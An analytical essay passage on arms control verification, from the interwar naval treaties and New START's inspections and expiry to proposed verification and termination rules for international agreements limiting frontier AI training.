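|---|---|---|---|
| Zara class, Italy (four heavy cruisers) | 10,000 | 11,300–11,700 | 13–17% |
| Littorio class, Italy (three battleships) | 35,000 | About 40,700 | 16% |
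| Mogami class, Japan (four light cruisers) | 8,500 | About 9,500 as designed, more as built | At least 12% |
| Bismarck, Germany (battleship) | 35,000 | About 41,700 | 19% |

Ships often came out a little heavy by accident. The American battleship Washington of 1941 was about 5 percent over its official weight. Overruns of 15 or 20 percent are much harder to explain as accidents, and Japan's designers planned the Mogami-class cruisers to be much heavier than their government declared.

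Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, but in 1935 it agreed with Britain to keep its fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's. The British Admiralty wanted the agreement partly to get reliable information about German shipbuilding, but the information it got about Germany's most important ship was wrong by nearly 7,000 tons.

The 1968 study found that the evidence did not support charges that Germany had built oversized capital ships. Yet the American Division of Naval Intelligence's *Tirpitz* (1942), a recognition sheet for Bismarck's sister ship, gives a fairly accurate figure of 41,500 tons.

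Such a figure was hard to get from outside. The sheet lists Tirpitz as 792 feet long at the waterline and 118 feet wide. If the hull filled 55 percent of the box formed by its length, width and draught, every extra foot of draught meant roughly 1,470 more tons. At 35,000 tons, the ship would then float only about four and a half feet higher than at 41,500. Fuel and boiler water, which the treaties did not count, could push the hull down by more than that, so an observer who saw a ship sitting low could not tell whether it exceeded the limit or was just carrying a full load.

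Four days after Bismarck sank, the Daily Express (1941) reported that a British officer who had watched the battle put the ship at nearer 50,000 tons, and certainly far above its official 35,000. Bismarck did weigh close to 50,000 tons fully loaded, but that included thousands of tons of fuel that a treaty inspector would have had to subtract.

Britain had a better opportunity in August 1936, when an explosion damaged the Zara-class cruiser Gorizia and the ship went to Gibraltar for repairs. British dockyard staff worked out that it was well over 10,000 tons. Japan had already given notice to end the Washington treaty, which had only four months left, and the discovery had no consequences.

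Foreign navies knew even less once the notices stopped. A false declaration had hidden about a sixth of Bismarck's weight, but Japan declared nothing about its next battleships and built them behind screens. Yamato, finished in December 1941, weighed more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, the largest ever put on a battleship. Late in the war, American intelligence still credited it with 16-inch guns.

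### Whether the cheating mattered

The undeclared weight in the table, plus that of Tirpitz, comes to about 40,000 tons across three navies, a little more than one full-size treaty battleship. The United States gave up far more strength by leaving its own fleet below the treaty limits for years.

The extra weight did help individual ships. The Zaras' side armour was 5.9 inches thick, about twice as thick as that of Italy's previous heavy cruisers. But in March 1941 a torpedo from a British aircraft stopped one of them, Pola, off southern Greece, and British forces sank it and two of its sister ships that night. An aircraft torpedo also jammed Bismarck's rudder, so the ship could not escape. Aircraft, which the naval treaties had not limited, did more to decide these battles than a few thousand tons of undeclared weight.

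Naval Gazing (2019) acknowledges extensive cheating but argues that it is unfair to call the treaties ineffective because of it. That seems right on the tonnage figures. The more serious weakness was that governments could do little about the cheating they caught except protest or leave the treaty.

Inspectors alone would not have ensured compliance. After the First World War, Allied commissions inspected Germany's disarmament under the Versailles treaty. They could report violations but not correct them, and the main penalty was to occupy German territory, which Britain often thought too drastic for the offence. The Allies increasingly let violations pass.

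The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that inspection had no meaningful connection with compliance, because the most heavily inspected treaty of the period was also the most violated. It thought compliance depended on whether a country had negotiated the terms or had them forced on it. That is plausible for Germany, which resented Versailles from the start. But inspectors also find violations that would otherwise go unrecorded, so an uninspected treaty will tend to look less violated than it was. The agency's favorable verdict on compliance with the naval treaties is a good example.

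Agreements without inspectors are still common. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they provide. Some have independent inspections, some require governments to report on themselves, and some only let the parties raise concerns. Nearly 40 percent have no oversight. By their count, 17 new agreements in the 1990s had independent verification, and none in the 2000s did. The count came out of a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026, so the sorting may be rough.

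### Satellites and the promise to leave them alone

SALT I, SALT II and the ABM Treaty also had no inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that each side relied on its own intelligence. The treaties called this "national technical means", mainly satellites, along with radar and other sensors that could follow missile tests.

Monitoring by satellites and other sensors works only if each side lets the other look. In SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union therefore promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and sensors or deliberately hide things from them. In effect, each accepted the other's spy satellites as a normal part of the agreement.

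The second promise had an exception for existing building practices, which soon caused an argument. In 1973 the United States began putting large shelters over Minuteman silos while it refitted them. Soviet officials complained that their satellites could not see what was going on underneath, and raised the matter in a joint commission that SALT I had set up for such questions. The United States said the shelters were only there to keep out the weather, but eventually cut their size by about half. Unlike the naval powers, the two sides could use the commission to settle a suspicion in private before it became a public accusation.

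### Factory gates and missile tests

Satellites could not reliably count mobile missiles, so under START I each side counted the other's missiles as they left the factory. The Congressional Research Service describes a fence around the assembly plant, with a single gate for any vehicle big enough to carry a missile's first stage. Inspectors from the other country watched the gate and used scales and other instruments to check what came out.

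After that, the two sides recorded each missile's serial number in a shared database and told each other when it moved to another site or left its base for an exercise. A side that retired a missile had to destroy it by an agreed method. An inspector who found a missile with an unlisted number, or a listed missile in the wrong place, would therefore have evidence of cheating without counting the whole force.

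The two sides also agreed not to encrypt the radio signals from test flights, because each needed the signals to measure the throw-weight of the other's missiles.

Factory monitoring became less useful as Russia built fewer missiles. An American inspector at the Votkinsk plant called the work "very monotonous" and said months could pass without a missile to inspect. New START dropped factory monitoring in 2011 and instead required 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the plant. The two sides still exchanged test data, up to five times a year, although none of New START's limits depended on the data.

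### New START's 18 inspections

New START extended the use of serial numbers from mobile missiles to every missile and bomber under the treaty. Mobile missiles in service had to stay at their bases except during declared movements, and spares could be kept only at listed sites such as depots and repair shops. Each country could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year to check the other's data.

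Ten of the 18 were at bases for missiles, submarines or bombers. To check the warheads on missiles, the inspectors followed a fixed order:

1. The hosts told them how many warheads each missile at the base was carrying.
2. The inspectors chose one missile.
3. The hosts opened it, with covers over the warheads that hid their design but not their number.
4. The inspectors counted the warheads and compared the result with what the hosts had told them.

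The order matters because the hosts had to commit themselves before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose.

The other eight of New START's 18 yearly inspections were at sites such as depots, repair shops and test ranges, where inspectors checked spare missiles and confirmed that the owner had destroyed the ones it had removed from the count. START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, but each base visit under New START combined two kinds of START I inspection, so its 18 inspections checked about as much.

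The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START, nearly all that the treaty allowed, when the pandemic stopped the visits in early 2020. They also sent each other more than 25,000 notices about their forces. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, before inspections had resumed.

### What ten random checks can catch

Each base visit let inspectors open only one missile, so ten visits a year covered a very small part of the force. Suppose a fraction *f* of the missiles carry more warheads than their owner has declared. The chance that *n* random checks find at least one of them is

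1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Imagine a country with 400 missiles that should carry one warhead each, which secretly adds two warheads to some of them.

| Share of missiles overloaded | Missiles | Extra warheads | Chance of discovery in one year (10 checks) | In five years (50 checks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 20 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 12.5% | 50 | 100 | 0.74 | Above 0.99 |
| 25% | 100 | 200 | 0.94 | Above 0.99 |

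Inspectors would probably miss a handful of extra warheads, but a handful makes no difference between countries with 1,550 each. A government that added 100 warheads, about 6 percent of the ceiling, would run a three-in-four risk of exposure within a year, which few governments would find attractive. The table suggests why ten checks were enough for a treaty under which only large violations mattered.

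The real chance of catching a violation was somewhat lower because some of the ten visits went to bomber bases. With six checks on missiles instead of ten, the chance of catching a 5 percent violation falls from 0.40 to 0.26. Inspectors also couldn't open missiles on a submarine at sea. Random checks can find only false declarations about listed missiles. Finding missiles hidden elsewhere depended on satellites, serial numbers and spies.

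The last years of New START suggest what inspections had added. In its report for 2024, the State Department said Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, published when the treaty expired, notes that this judgment came from national technical means, since inspectors had not visited for years. Even so, American officials were confident that Russia had not gone far over the limits.

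It's impressive that American analysts could say so much from a distance. But their wording was hedged, and a government can't easily confront another over a violation that may have happened. Inspections might not have settled the matter, since ten a year would usually miss an excess of eight warheads. Losing the data exchange probably mattered more than losing inspections, because it would have required Russia to declare a total that the analysts could test against their other evidence.

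The Federation of American Scientists doubts that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will be welcome on each other's bases any time soon. It suggests that countries use government and commercial satellites to count silos, mobile launchers, submarine tubes and bombers, with some cooperation from the country being watched. That could work fairly well for launchers, but countries would still largely have to guess how many warheads each missile carries, as they did in the 1970s.

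### Checking how AI chips are used

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines what an AI agreement could borrow from nuclear inspections. It covers treaties that stop countries from getting nuclear weapons, treaties that limited American and Soviet forces, and test bans. The strongest verification system of each kind has no known major failure, and it detected the few serious violations that have come to light. The true record may be slightly worse, since violations that stayed secret would not be counted.

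Weaker inspection systems have failed. International inspectors used to concentrate on the nuclear sites that governments had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. Inspectors under an AI agreement could make the same mistake if they watched declared data centers closely but made little effort to find others.

Baker concluded that with enough preparation, checking large training runs need be no harder than the work nuclear inspectors already do. Governments might not like to reveal where their data centers are, but nearly all have disclosed their nuclear power facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed their missile bases. In 2023 he roughly estimated that inspecting data centers would cost about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less, but the stock of AI chips has grown enormously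 since then.

He recommended that engineers develop affordable ways to check what a chip has been doing without exposing the user's secrets, and that governments set up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers they could expand in a crisis. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, tried out inspections on intermediate-range missiles before allowing them for long-range missiles.

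*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers the technical side in more detail and describes six methods for verifying activities that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers had described their declared work truthfully and that nobody was doing undeclared work, either at a known data center or on hidden chips.

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
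|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it does | The other side may not trust whoever supplied the chip |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate total computing from electricity use and re-run parts of the declared work to see whether it adds up | Inspectors need their own trusted computers |
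| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepts and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Any one of these methods, if fully developed, could in principle verify an agreement alone, and several together would cover each other's weaknesses. But only the last three are close to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress on them. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend mostly on people, as the naval treaties did.

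The sampling formula helps with some of this work, such as re-running randomly chosen parts of a declared training run to check the developer's record. If 1 percent of that record is false, 300 checks would catch at least one false part 95 percent of the time. Running hundreds of these checks on computers costs far less than sending inspectors to missile bases. But AI chips don't always give exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation, and inspectors would also need a way to recognize code or data designed to fool the check.

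Random checks are less useful for finding missing chips than for finding overloaded missiles. A militarily important number of overloaded missiles is a large fraction of a country's force, whereas a dangerous number of AI chips may be a tiny fraction of the stock. If 10,000 chips disappeared from a register of 15 million, ten random checks would have less than a 1 percent chance of detecting the loss. For a 95 percent chance, inspectors would need to check about 4,500 chips. This is possible, since they could check many on one visit, but it would probably be easier to track chips from the few factories that make them, as inspectors did with mobile missiles under START I.

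Inspectors would also have less time. Rivals had about three years between the laying of a battleship's keel and its completion, and a country caught with extra warheads on a missile could remove them. Training a large model takes months, and afterwards anyone who has a copy can keep using it. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run only after it has finished provides information but no warning. Checks on chip use would therefore have to take place while the chips were running.

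### What inspectors would learn

Inspectors may learn things that have nothing to do with the treaty. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, consider this an important obstacle to arms control. The transparency one side needs to confirm that the other is complying can also expose weaknesses it could exploit in an arms race or a war. If inspectors need to see a lot to confirm compliance, a government may prefer no agreement.

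Russia wanted to hide the design of its warheads, and the United States needed only to count them, so New START allowed covers that hid the design but left the number visible. Checking was also easier because a missile base contains little except the weapons that the treaty limits.

Daley argues that data centers are harder to inspect because they mix permitted and forbidden work. To check whether a training run had stayed under an agreed limit, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Inspectors could also learn from the answers how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do secret work and how a leading company organizes its research.

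Even summary reports could reveal a lot. Regular figures on chip use, for example, might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, especially if an analyst compared them with satellite pictures, hiring and electricity use. Governments would also have to worry about what better AI systems might later extract from data they had already handed over.

Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better monitoring technology might not help, because it would also make spying more effective.

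The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 illustrate the politics of verification. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt its government was willing to accept, rather than a scientific finding about how many inspections were enough. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

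Daley's loop is an argument about incentives, and there is no AI agreement to test it on. The nuclear record gives some reason to think he is too pessimistic. Most governments have accepted regular international inspections of civilian nuclear plants, even though these plants have commercial secrets and could be turned to military use. However, inspectors can weigh and seal a nuclear plant's material, while the evidence they would want from a data center is often the information its owner most wants to protect.

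Data centers have no equivalent of the warhead cover. Daley says it would need "filterability", meaning that the inspected country could confirm for itself what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told. Cryptography may make this possible, since it can sometimes prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would work against a hostile government.

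He therefore wants governments, companies and independent scientists to start testing monitoring systems together before any treaty talks harden their positions. An international group of seismologists did this for nuclear tests over two decades, and its methods later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

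## How the limits ended

Accusations of cheating helped to end only one of the eight ceilings, SALT II. Four others expired on dates set in advance, and no country used the withdrawal clause in any of the five nuclear agreements. The table also includes two related agreements: the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 and the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences.

| Agreement | Time in force | Early exit | How it ended |
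|---|---|---|---|
| Washington (1922) | 13 years | Two years' notice, effective at the end of 1936 at the earliest | Japan gave notice |
| London (1930) | 6 years | None, but a party could exceed its quotas if an outsider's building threatened it | Expired |
| Anglo-German (1935) | 4 years | None | Germany renounced it |
| Second London (1936) | 2 years | None, but a party could exceed the limits if an outsider did | War |
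| SALT I (1972) | 5 years | Six months' notice | Expired, though both sides kept to it |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | 30 years | Six months' notice | The United States withdrew |
| SALT II (1979) | Never, but both sides mostly observed it for seven years | Six months' notice | The United States exceeded a limit |
| START I (1991) | 15 years | Six months' notice | Expired |
| Moscow (2002) | 8 years | Three months' notice | New START replaced it |
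| New START (2010) | 15 years | Three months' notice | Expired after its one extension |

The nuclear agreements, except the Moscow Treaty, allowed a country to withdraw only if it declared that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests, though each country could judge this for itself.

### Japan's notice

The Washington treaty's exits are in Articles XXI to XXIII of the text in Foreign Relations of the United States.

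- Under Article XXI, any party could call a conference if it thought that changed circumstances had affected its naval security. The United States also had to arrange one after eight years to consider new technology. Neither conference could change the treaty unless the parties agreed.
- Article XXII let a party at war suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended. If the others could not then agree on temporary changes, each of them could suspend its own obligations too. But even in wartime, nobody could rearm a ship listed for scrapping.
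- Article XXIII let any party end the treaty with two years' notice, without giving a reason. The treaty would then end for all five, though not before December 31, 1936.

The Washington Naval Treaty bound its five parties for more than thirteen years, during which a party at peace could not lawfully withdraw on its own. A party to New START, by contrast, could have left in any year.

Japan no longer accepted its ratio and gave notice on December 29, 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the close of 1936. It would have lost little by waiting, because the treaty did not renew automatically for a further term. Notice in March 1935, for example, would have ended it in March 1937.

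Because the treaty ended for everyone, the other four signatories did not have to stay within limits that no longer applied to Japan. But its end also removed the limits between Britain and the United States, which had no wish to race each other.

Article XXIII required the parties to hold a conference within a year of any notice of termination. They met in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out the next month when the others again refused a common upper limit. The limits applied throughout the two-year notice period. Britain laid down the battleships King George V and Prince of Wales on January 1, 1937, the first day after the treaty ended.

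### The Anglo-German agreement and Richelieu

In June 1935, six months after Japan's notice, Britain agreed without French consent to let Germany build a fleet up to 35 percent the size of Britain's, far more than the Versailles treaty allowed. The two governments described the ratio as permanent, and Germany promised to keep to it whatever other countries built. Hitler renounced the agreement on April 28, 1939, blaming British hostility, while the German surface fleet was still well below its limit.

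France broke the Washington treaty's building schedule four months after the Anglo-German deal. The schedule, as amended in 1930, let France lay down 70,000 tons of new battleships before the end of 1936. It had used 53,000 tons on Dunkerque and Strasbourg. In October 1935 it laid down Richelieu, officially 35,000 tons, which brought the total to 88,000. When Britain objected, France replied that Britain had already set aside the Versailles limits for Germany.

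The battleship Richelieu was within the treaty's limit for a single ship, but France began building it fourteen months before it lawfully could. The breach had no serious consequences for France, partly because the treaty was already due to end.

### Rising limits in the 1936 treaty

The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, in March 1936. It kept the limit of 35,000 tons for each battleship and lowered the limit on guns from 16 inches to 14, but set no quotas on total tonnage. The parties could exceed some limits if countries outside the treaty did not accept them, but the treaty had no general withdrawal clause.

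The first such clause would raise the gun limit from 14 inches back to 16 if any of the five Washington powers had not agreed to the lower limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States changed the design of its next two battleships, North Carolina and Washington, from twelve 14-inch guns to nine 16-inch ones. It was too late to redesign their armour, which was meant to stop 14-inch shells. Britain kept 14-inch guns on its own ships because it had already started building them and did not want a delay.

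If a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired an oversized ship, Article 25 let each party exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required. A party using this right had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, then wait three months while they tried to keep the increase small.

In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan whether it was building battleships above the limits in the 1936 London Naval Treaty, and Japan refused to say. The three governments gave notice under Article 25 of the treaty on March 31 and agreed on June 30 to raise the limit to 45,000 tons. Article 25 required an actual oversized ship, but they had only inferred one from Japan's silence. The inference was correct. Yamato was already under construction and would far exceed even the new limit.

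The United States designed its Iowa-class battleships for the new limit. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being, so the parties were still trying to hold ship sizes down even after the increase.

The treaty also let a party change its yearly building programme if its security required it, after three months of consultation, but not merely because another party was building many ships within the limits. The treaty was due to run until the end of 1942, with talks on a successor due to start in late 1940. Britain went to war in September 1939 and suspended its obligations, as Article 24 allowed. Under Article 29, nothing in the treaty would be a precedent for any future one.

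### SALT II and the ABM Treaty

President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on it. President Ronald Reagan had opposed the treaty, but in 1982 he said the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

This informal arrangement outlasted the treaty's term, which would have ended in December 1985. In May 1986 Reagan, citing Soviet violations and the Soviet build-up, announced that SALT would no longer determine American decisions. That November the air force put its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles into service, which took the United States over the combined ceiling of 1,320 for MIRVed launchers and bombers carrying cruise missiles. The United States did not have to give notice, because SALT II had never become binding. The Soviet Union said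 it would keep to the limits for the time being.

The ABM Treaty had no end date. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. He said it stopped the United States from defending itself against missiles from terrorists or "rogue" states. Neither was a party to the treaty, and he did not accuse Russia of cheating. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II and its ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

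### New START's extension and suspension

New START was due to run for ten years, until February 2021, and the parties could extend it once by up to five years. President Trump negotiated seriously only in the last months of 2020. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, and Russia refused. Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to the full five-year extension days before the treaty was due to expire.

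In early 2023 Putin announced that Russia was "suspending" its participation in New START. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that future talks must include France and Britain. Russia stopped sending data and notices, and the United States did the same. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the American government called the move legally invalid. Suspension let Russia end inspections and data exchanges while keeping the ceilings, which a formal withdrawal would have removed.

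American and Soviet negotiators usually kept nuclear limits separate from their other quarrels, although they could not do so over Afghanistan. Russia now rejects that separation. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said two days before New START expired that even a dialogue on strategic stability would require the United States to improve its whole approach to Russia. China takes a similar view, and stopped nuclear talks with Washington in 2024 over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan.

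### China and the expiry of New START

On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for one year after it expired, without verification. Trump called it a good idea, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Just before the treaty expired, American and Russian officials reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi. The Kremlin confirmed the talks, but American officials did not. New START expired on February 5, 2026, and Trump said he wanted a better, modernized treaty.

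The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said two American priorities for a new agreement were to take account of all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range and novel ones, and to address what he called the "breakout growth" of China's arsenal. China replied that it would not join disarmament talks at this stage because the United States and Russia had a special responsibility to make cuts first.

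American officials had worried about China's arsenal well before Trump's second term. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, a senior Biden adviser, said the United States might need to deploy more warheads unless other countries' arsenals stopped growing. New START's ceilings were based on a balance between the United States and Russia. With China's arsenal at about 600 warheads and growing, some Americans thought the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads might no longer be enough to deter both rivals.

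New START had no clause like Article 25 that would have allowed the parties to raise the ceilings together in response to an outsider. Such a clause might have let the United States respond to China without losing every limit on Russia. But Russia could have used the same increase, and the United States would then have faced more Russian warheads as well as more Chinese ones.

Washington ignored a one-year offer, and Trump's officials seem to have preferred to keep their options open and press for talks that included China. The growth of China's arsenal doesn't fully explain this choice. China would still have had far fewer warheads than the United States when the year ended, and Trump said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without China.

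### What has happened since February 2026

Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament on February 11 that Russia was still respecting the old limits and would do so as long as the United States did. The year for which Putin offered to observe them ends in February 2027. The two governments stopped exchanging data in 2023, so no official count shows whether either has added warheads.

The United States has prepared for a possible increase in its deployed force. DiNanno said it had warheads in reserve that the president could order back into service. Congress had also provided $62 million to start reopening disabled submarine launch tubes after March 1, 2026. Democrats in both houses introduced resolutions urging the president not to enlarge the force and to negotiate with Russia.

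American and Chinese officials met quietly during the year to discuss American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On the morning of the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building weapons, it asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 of its own, which he called "a hard thing to do".

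The summit produced only a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks. Xi Jinping's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, which may be a small sign of flexibility. But the next day Ryabkov saw no grounds for saying that formal arms control talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China included (Коммерсантъ's *Рябков* (2026)).

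Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that no negotiations were under way by December. He wants the United States, Russia and China, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. The freeze would postpone the argument about ratios, but China would have to stop building while it had less than half of what New START allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy.

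### Notice periods and breakout times

Notice of withdrawal protects the other parties only if they can use the time to respond. How much time they need depends on how quickly the departing country can build up.

| Agreement | Notice | Time to exceed the ceiling substantially |
|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty | Two years | About three years to build a battleship, plus design work |
| New START | Three months | Many months to load more warheads on submarines, and several years to refill 50 empty silos |
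| Proposed AI agreement (Finke) | Four months | About 4 to 12 months to build a large data center |

The Washington treaty provided the longest warning. Japan finished the battleship Yamato in December 1941, almost seven years after giving notice of withdrawal. The United States had finished North Carolina and Washington that spring, even though it started building them only after the treaty ended.

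New START required three months' notice of withdrawal, but a full build-up would have taken longer. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, but each boat would have to return to port in turn. It could also add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. They have room for 800, but only about half the missiles use a suitable reentry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead as it falls. Russia could add about 400 warheads on land and 200 to 300 at sea.

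Loading more weapons onto bombers would be much faster. The United States has up to 800 nuclear weapons available for them, many stored at the bomber bases, and could load those within days or weeks. It could have done this under New START without giving notice, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many weapons it carried.

Building a new AI data center takes longer than loading bombers, but a country that already has large ones would not need to wait. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough chips to do a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest proposed limit, in about ten minutes. A run a thousand times larger would have taken about a week. If a treaty allowed companies to keep such clusters for serving customers, a country could exceed the training limit almost as soon as it was free to do so. The other parties could respond just as quickly if they had kept clusters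 and staff ready, but a country that had sold its chips or let its research teams go would fall behind.

### A fixed term and four months' notice for AI

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how a limit on training compute might end. He surveyed the termination rules of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of these rules sets conditions for ending a treaty because its goal has been achieved. They mostly deal with countries that want to leave early.

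Finke distinguishes a "relaxation condition", which would raise the limit, from a "termination condition", which would end the agreement. He judges possible conditions by four standards:

- whether they track the real danger
- whether everyone can tell when they are met
- how much freedom they leave each country
- whether earlier treaties have used them successfully

A fixed end date is clear and has good precedents, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research would be a better guide to the danger, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough. The limit could also end after a long period without AI accidents. This would be easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose.

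His solution is to set an end date first and work out the conditions later. The limit would apply for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end.

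That final choice resembles New START's. A country could end the limit by refusing both the conditions and the extension, unless the treaty let a smaller group of countries decide. Finke also warns that developers expecting the limit to end could spend its last years preparing to expand, and that lobbyists could organize around the expiry date.

He would let a country leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He considers an outsider that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data center. The fastest large AI data center so far took about four months to build, and the fastest one planned for a gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, will take twelve. With four months' notice, the parties could resume development before the outsider caught up. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study,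 about 28 percent had a notice period of four months or less.

Four months' notice makes sense for that case, but Finke chose it to protect the country that leaves. The countries that stay would usually want more notice. A treaty could include both a quick way to raise the limits if an outsider exceeded them and a much longer notice period for a party that simply changed its mind. The 1936 naval treaty nearly did this.

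Finke's approach also fits a pause better than a cap on AI power. Unlike a pause, a cap meant to stop one country or company from dominating the others has no natural end, because the danger would return whenever the cap was lifted.

### Gan's agreement clock

An agreement may become harder to keep even if nobody leaves. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue safety research, and their computing power keeps doubling every six months.

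The follower might secretly resume development. If it started when the pause began, it would need 12 months to catch up, since it would learn partly from the leader's existing work but this would help less as the gap closed. If it started later, it would have more computing power and would need only 8.6 months after a one-year pause, or 5.7 months after two years. The longer the pause lasted, the less time the leader would therefore have to discover the cheating and respond, even though the gap between the two countries' official AI systems had not changed.

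Gan then asks whether each country would prefer to comply. He assigns these values to the possible outcomes:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly while the other stays paused | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other advances | 0.6 |

The values combine the chance of catastrophe, each country's share of control over advanced AI, and the costs of development. Gan assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances, and 40 percent if both race.

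If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country resumes development and both end up in a race worth 1.0. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. Cheating is worth no more than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Suppose inspectors would find cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the country has *w* months to respond. The chance of catching it in time is

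1 − *e*^(−*mw*)

which reaches 32 percent when *mw* = 0.383. A shorter response time therefore requires more monitoring.

Monitoring at that rate lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the difference between pausing together and racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, about 0.056. The response time must then be at least 0.383/0.056, about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months of the pause. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raised it.

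| Change in the assumptions | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

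The month-31.8 result reflects a limit of the model. Gan's calculation no longer applies by then because the 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan says there is no evidence for setting two of the main values, which are what a country gains from surviving and what it gains from controlling AI. He chose the value for the monitoring cost as an illustration. He also assumes that the follower wins something decisive by overtaking the paused leader. But in his simulation, a leader that waited until the end of the pause would still reach the most advanced stage of AI first.

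Some of his alternative assumptions give a much shorter agreement. The broader scenario behind the model has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. At that level of danger, the leader would rather tolerate cheating than race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat would become believable after 6.1 months, once safety research had reduced the danger, and cooperation would hold only until month 10.4.

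The direction of the main result is more convincing than the dates, because more computing power makes a secret programme faster. The result supports limiting chips as well as training. If neither country's computing power grew during the pause, the follower would need more than 12 months to catch up however late it started, and Gan's basic condition for cooperation would still hold. But secret improvements in algorithms could shorten that time.

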